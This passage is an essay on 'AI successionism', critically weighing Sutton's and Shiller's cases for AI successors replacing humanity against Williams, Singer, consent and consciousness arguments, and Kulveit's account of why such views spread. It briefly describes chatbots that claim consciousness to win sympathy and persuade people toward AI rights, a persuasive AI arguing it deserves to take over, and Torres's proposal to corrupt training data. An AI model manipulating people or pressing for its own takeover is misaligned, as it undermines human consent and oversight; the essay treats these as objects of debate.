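Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring, and whether to feel pride or horror. Patel objected that kinship alone is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He would rather give AI systems the values that parents try to give their children, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone agrees on. He said that humanity's record so far is poor, that most people never controlled governments or nuclear weapons anyway, and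 that it would be wrong to feel entitled to a good future merely because humans were here first.

Sutton's point about control is true, but having little power over a decision is usually a reason to want more. People who can't control nuclear weapons still have an interest in not being bombed. Sutton did accept that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession is certain whether or not people agree, they can't refuse it as a whole. They might still be able to choose how it affects them, for example whether to enhance their own minds or live under AI institutions.

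According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also suggested treating some AI systems more as citizens than as tools, and said that humans and AI could live together peacefully without having exactly the same goals. Citizens with different goals live under laws that forbid them to kill one another, so this proposal doesn't support replacing anyone.

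### Shiller's argument for replacement

The most careful argument for replacement is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that are conscious and can love, create and be happy, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and self-destructive desires.

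He starts from a judgement most people share, that it is wrong to keep heating the planet for a small economic gain if the harm to future people will be much larger. This seems true even though a different climate policy would cause different people to meet and have different children, so the victims would otherwise never have existed. The wrong must therefore have something to do with choosing a worse future over a better one, rather than with making particular people worse off.

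If that is the explanation, Shiller argues, people should also choose a much better future over an ordinary one when doing so requires only a fairly small sacrifice from them. He finds no convincing distinction between lowering the well-being of future generations and declining to raise it. If artificial beings could live far better lives than humans and use land, energy and materials more efficiently, the same principle would favour giving them those resources and letting humanity end.

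His strict conditions rule out force and suicide and leave everyone free to have children. He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans living in comfort among their artificial descendants. He says replacing humanity would be "good and decent", but takes no position on whether it would be a duty.

Shiller responds to the objection that human imperfections make life richer. He argues that designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles and weaknesses improve a life, whereas evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he thinks it is probably easier to build a good body and mind from scratch than to repair one that nobody designed. He also thinks artificial beings could be more varied than humans. If the survival of the species has value in itself, he adds, a token number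 of people living in small communities would probably be enough to preserve it.

One reply to the argument is that we owe future people decent lives, not the best lives possible. This explains why wrecking the climate is wrong without implying that decent human lives should make way for better ones. It is less extreme than the view Shiller considers, that we owe future generations very little. But it gives no reason to prefer a wonderful future to a merely decent one, which many people would find hard to accept.

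The claim about resources is weaker. Shiller is mainly thinking of resources on Earth, but Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so beings advanced enough to live on sunlight elsewhere could leave the planet to humans while giving up very little. Anyone who wanted as much well-being as possible would still regret that small loss, but it would hardly justify the end of a species.

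Shiller's argument also gives little support to the view that many kinds of intelligence should compete. The successors he describes are good because their designers chose good traits, and humans hand over the world by choice. In a contest for resources, designers who cared mainly about growth could win, and those successors might never inherit the world. He allows that readers may treat his paper as evidence that one of his assumptions is false.

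### Speciesism and the human point of view

When Page called Musk a specieist, he was using an idea from the debate about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defined it as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He compared it to racism, which also gives less weight to people's interests because of their group.

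Singer argues that similar interests deserve equal weight. If a pig and a child would suffer equally, the pig's pain matters as much as the child's. This does not require treating every being alike. Singer thinks killing a being who has plans for the future is usually worse than killing one who has no idea of a future. If a chatbot has no experiences, and so no interests, a person can care more about a human than about the chatbot without prejudice. By the same reasoning, an AI with a richer life than ours might have stronger interests than we do.

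The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some preference for humans is not a prejudice. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he denied that this preference depends on thinking humans are important to the universe. On his view, the universe has no point of view, and things matter only to beings who care about them. Our values grow out of human life, so we should expect being human to count for something in them. This is almost the opposite of Sutton's invitation to step outside the human perspective.

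Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who arrived on Earth, studied humans, and fairly concluded that the world would be better without humans. He thought that someone who accepted this reasoning and helped the aliens would have gone badly wrong, and that the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" Singer answered that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason, and that racists could ask it too.

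Williams thought favouring humans was different from racism. Racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about other races, whereas someone who pulls a stranger out of a river needs no reason beyond the fact that a human being is drowning. Most people do think this way, but they could be wrong, and most people once thought the same way about their own tribe. His essay is more convincing as a defence of humans who resist being replaced than as a reason to ignore the suffering of conscious machines.

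### Existing people and consent

People can oppose replacement without settling this dispute, because human interests would still count even if a conscious AI's interests counted equally. Similarly, people who reject racism would be horrified by the suggestion that an unhappy nation should make way for a happier one.

Most of the eight billion or so people alive now want to go on living and want their children or friends to live too. Replacing them by force or by driving them into poverty would violate those interests, however happy the successors were. Patel's guest and Shiller agree at least that people should not have the change forced on them.

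Real consent would be very hard to obtain. A majority can't consent to other people's deaths on their behalf, and even an orderly decline in births would need nearly everyone to take part. If each generation were half the size of the one before, as would happen with roughly one child per woman, eight billion people would die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But humanity would survive if one person in a thousand refused and this group grew by a fifth in each generation. Its eight million members would have eight billion descendants after 38 generations.

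So a successionist who keeps Shiller's conditions should expect humans to remain. A successionist who insists on replacement would eventually have to prevent the people who refused it from having children, or take their resources.

### Consciousness and the worth of successors

Replacing humans with AI would also risk leaving successors that are not conscious. Shiller argues that if artificial minds behave as humans do because of similar internal processes, people should conclude that those minds have similar experiences, as people do with animals. This is reasonable, but it depends on the processes actually being similar. Today's language models learned to write about feelings from text by people who had them, so their descriptions of an inner life are poor evidence that they have one.

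Theories of consciousness differ on what to look for. On the *global workspace* theory, a mind is conscious of information when that information is available to many specialised parts at once, and a computer program could in principle do this. On *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects, so an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked several AI systems for signs of consciousness drawn from leading theories that, like global workspace theory, would allow a program to be conscious. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

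Someone who wants only to maximise expected value could still favour replacing humans with AI successors, even if unsure whether the successors would be conscious. Suppose the human future has a value of 1, and the successors' future is worth 3 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. If there is an even chance that they are conscious, replacing humans has an expected value of 1.5, which is more than the value of keeping them.

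It would be better still to wait until people could find out whether the successors were conscious, and replace themselves only if so. The expected value would then be 2 (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), so waiting would be worth it unless the delay destroyed more than a quarter of that value. Science may never give a clear answer, and replacing humanity without one would mean ending a kind of life known to be conscious for one that might not be, with no way to correct the mistake. Shiller himself calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know, though he warns that the doubt may not last.

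### Why successionist ideas spread

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why these views attract people in AI. He treats ideas as things that spread or die out for reasons that may have little to do with their truth. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of human skills becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side of history, and remember that technology has usually made life better. These thoughts are hard to reconcile. Believing that AI's triumph over humanity would be noble resolves the conflict and lets builders see themselves as heroes.

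Kulveit finds existing ingredients for such an ideology in contempt for human failings, the campaign against speciesism, Moravec's description of intelligent machines as our children, and the belief that progress can't be stopped. For the last, he quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. He adds that AI systems may spread some of these ideas themselves, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can win sympathy and support.

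The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. One could test it by asking whether people who work on advanced AI are more drawn to succession than similar people in other fields, and whether those most troubled by the risks are most likely to adopt the belief. Even if the explanation is true, it doesn't show that the belief is false, a question Kulveit says he is mostly setting aside. Motives could also explain why people reject succession. Shiller suspects that people reject his conclusion because they are attached to their own kind, and the wish to think oneself irreplaceable is surely at least as common as the wish to be a hero of progress.

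Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to overrule them are force and trickery. He argues that humans don't understand consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible decision for everyone who might ever live. He warns against confusing skill at persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, because some chatbots that aren't wise already persuade people to campaign for AI rights. So a very persuasive AI's assurance that it deserved to take over would be weak evidence that it did. He also accuses successionists of defending the mild claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then treating this as a defense of the kind likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

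The debate has since moved beyond researchers. On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Torres doubts this, given what Altman has said about merging, and argues that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, including many who fear AI, expects a digital future in which biological humans have no place. Torres proposes boycotts, protests, regulation and deliberately corrupting AI companies' training data. Torres treats merging and replacement as much the same threat, which seems hasty, because someone who chooses a brain implant does not thereby end anyone else's way of life.

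Kulveit leaves open that humanity might choose to hand over some of its power, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and together. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, so he and Kulveit disagree less about what would make a succession legitimate than about whether to welcome the one they expect. A succession that came about through a contest for resources would not require anyone's consent.
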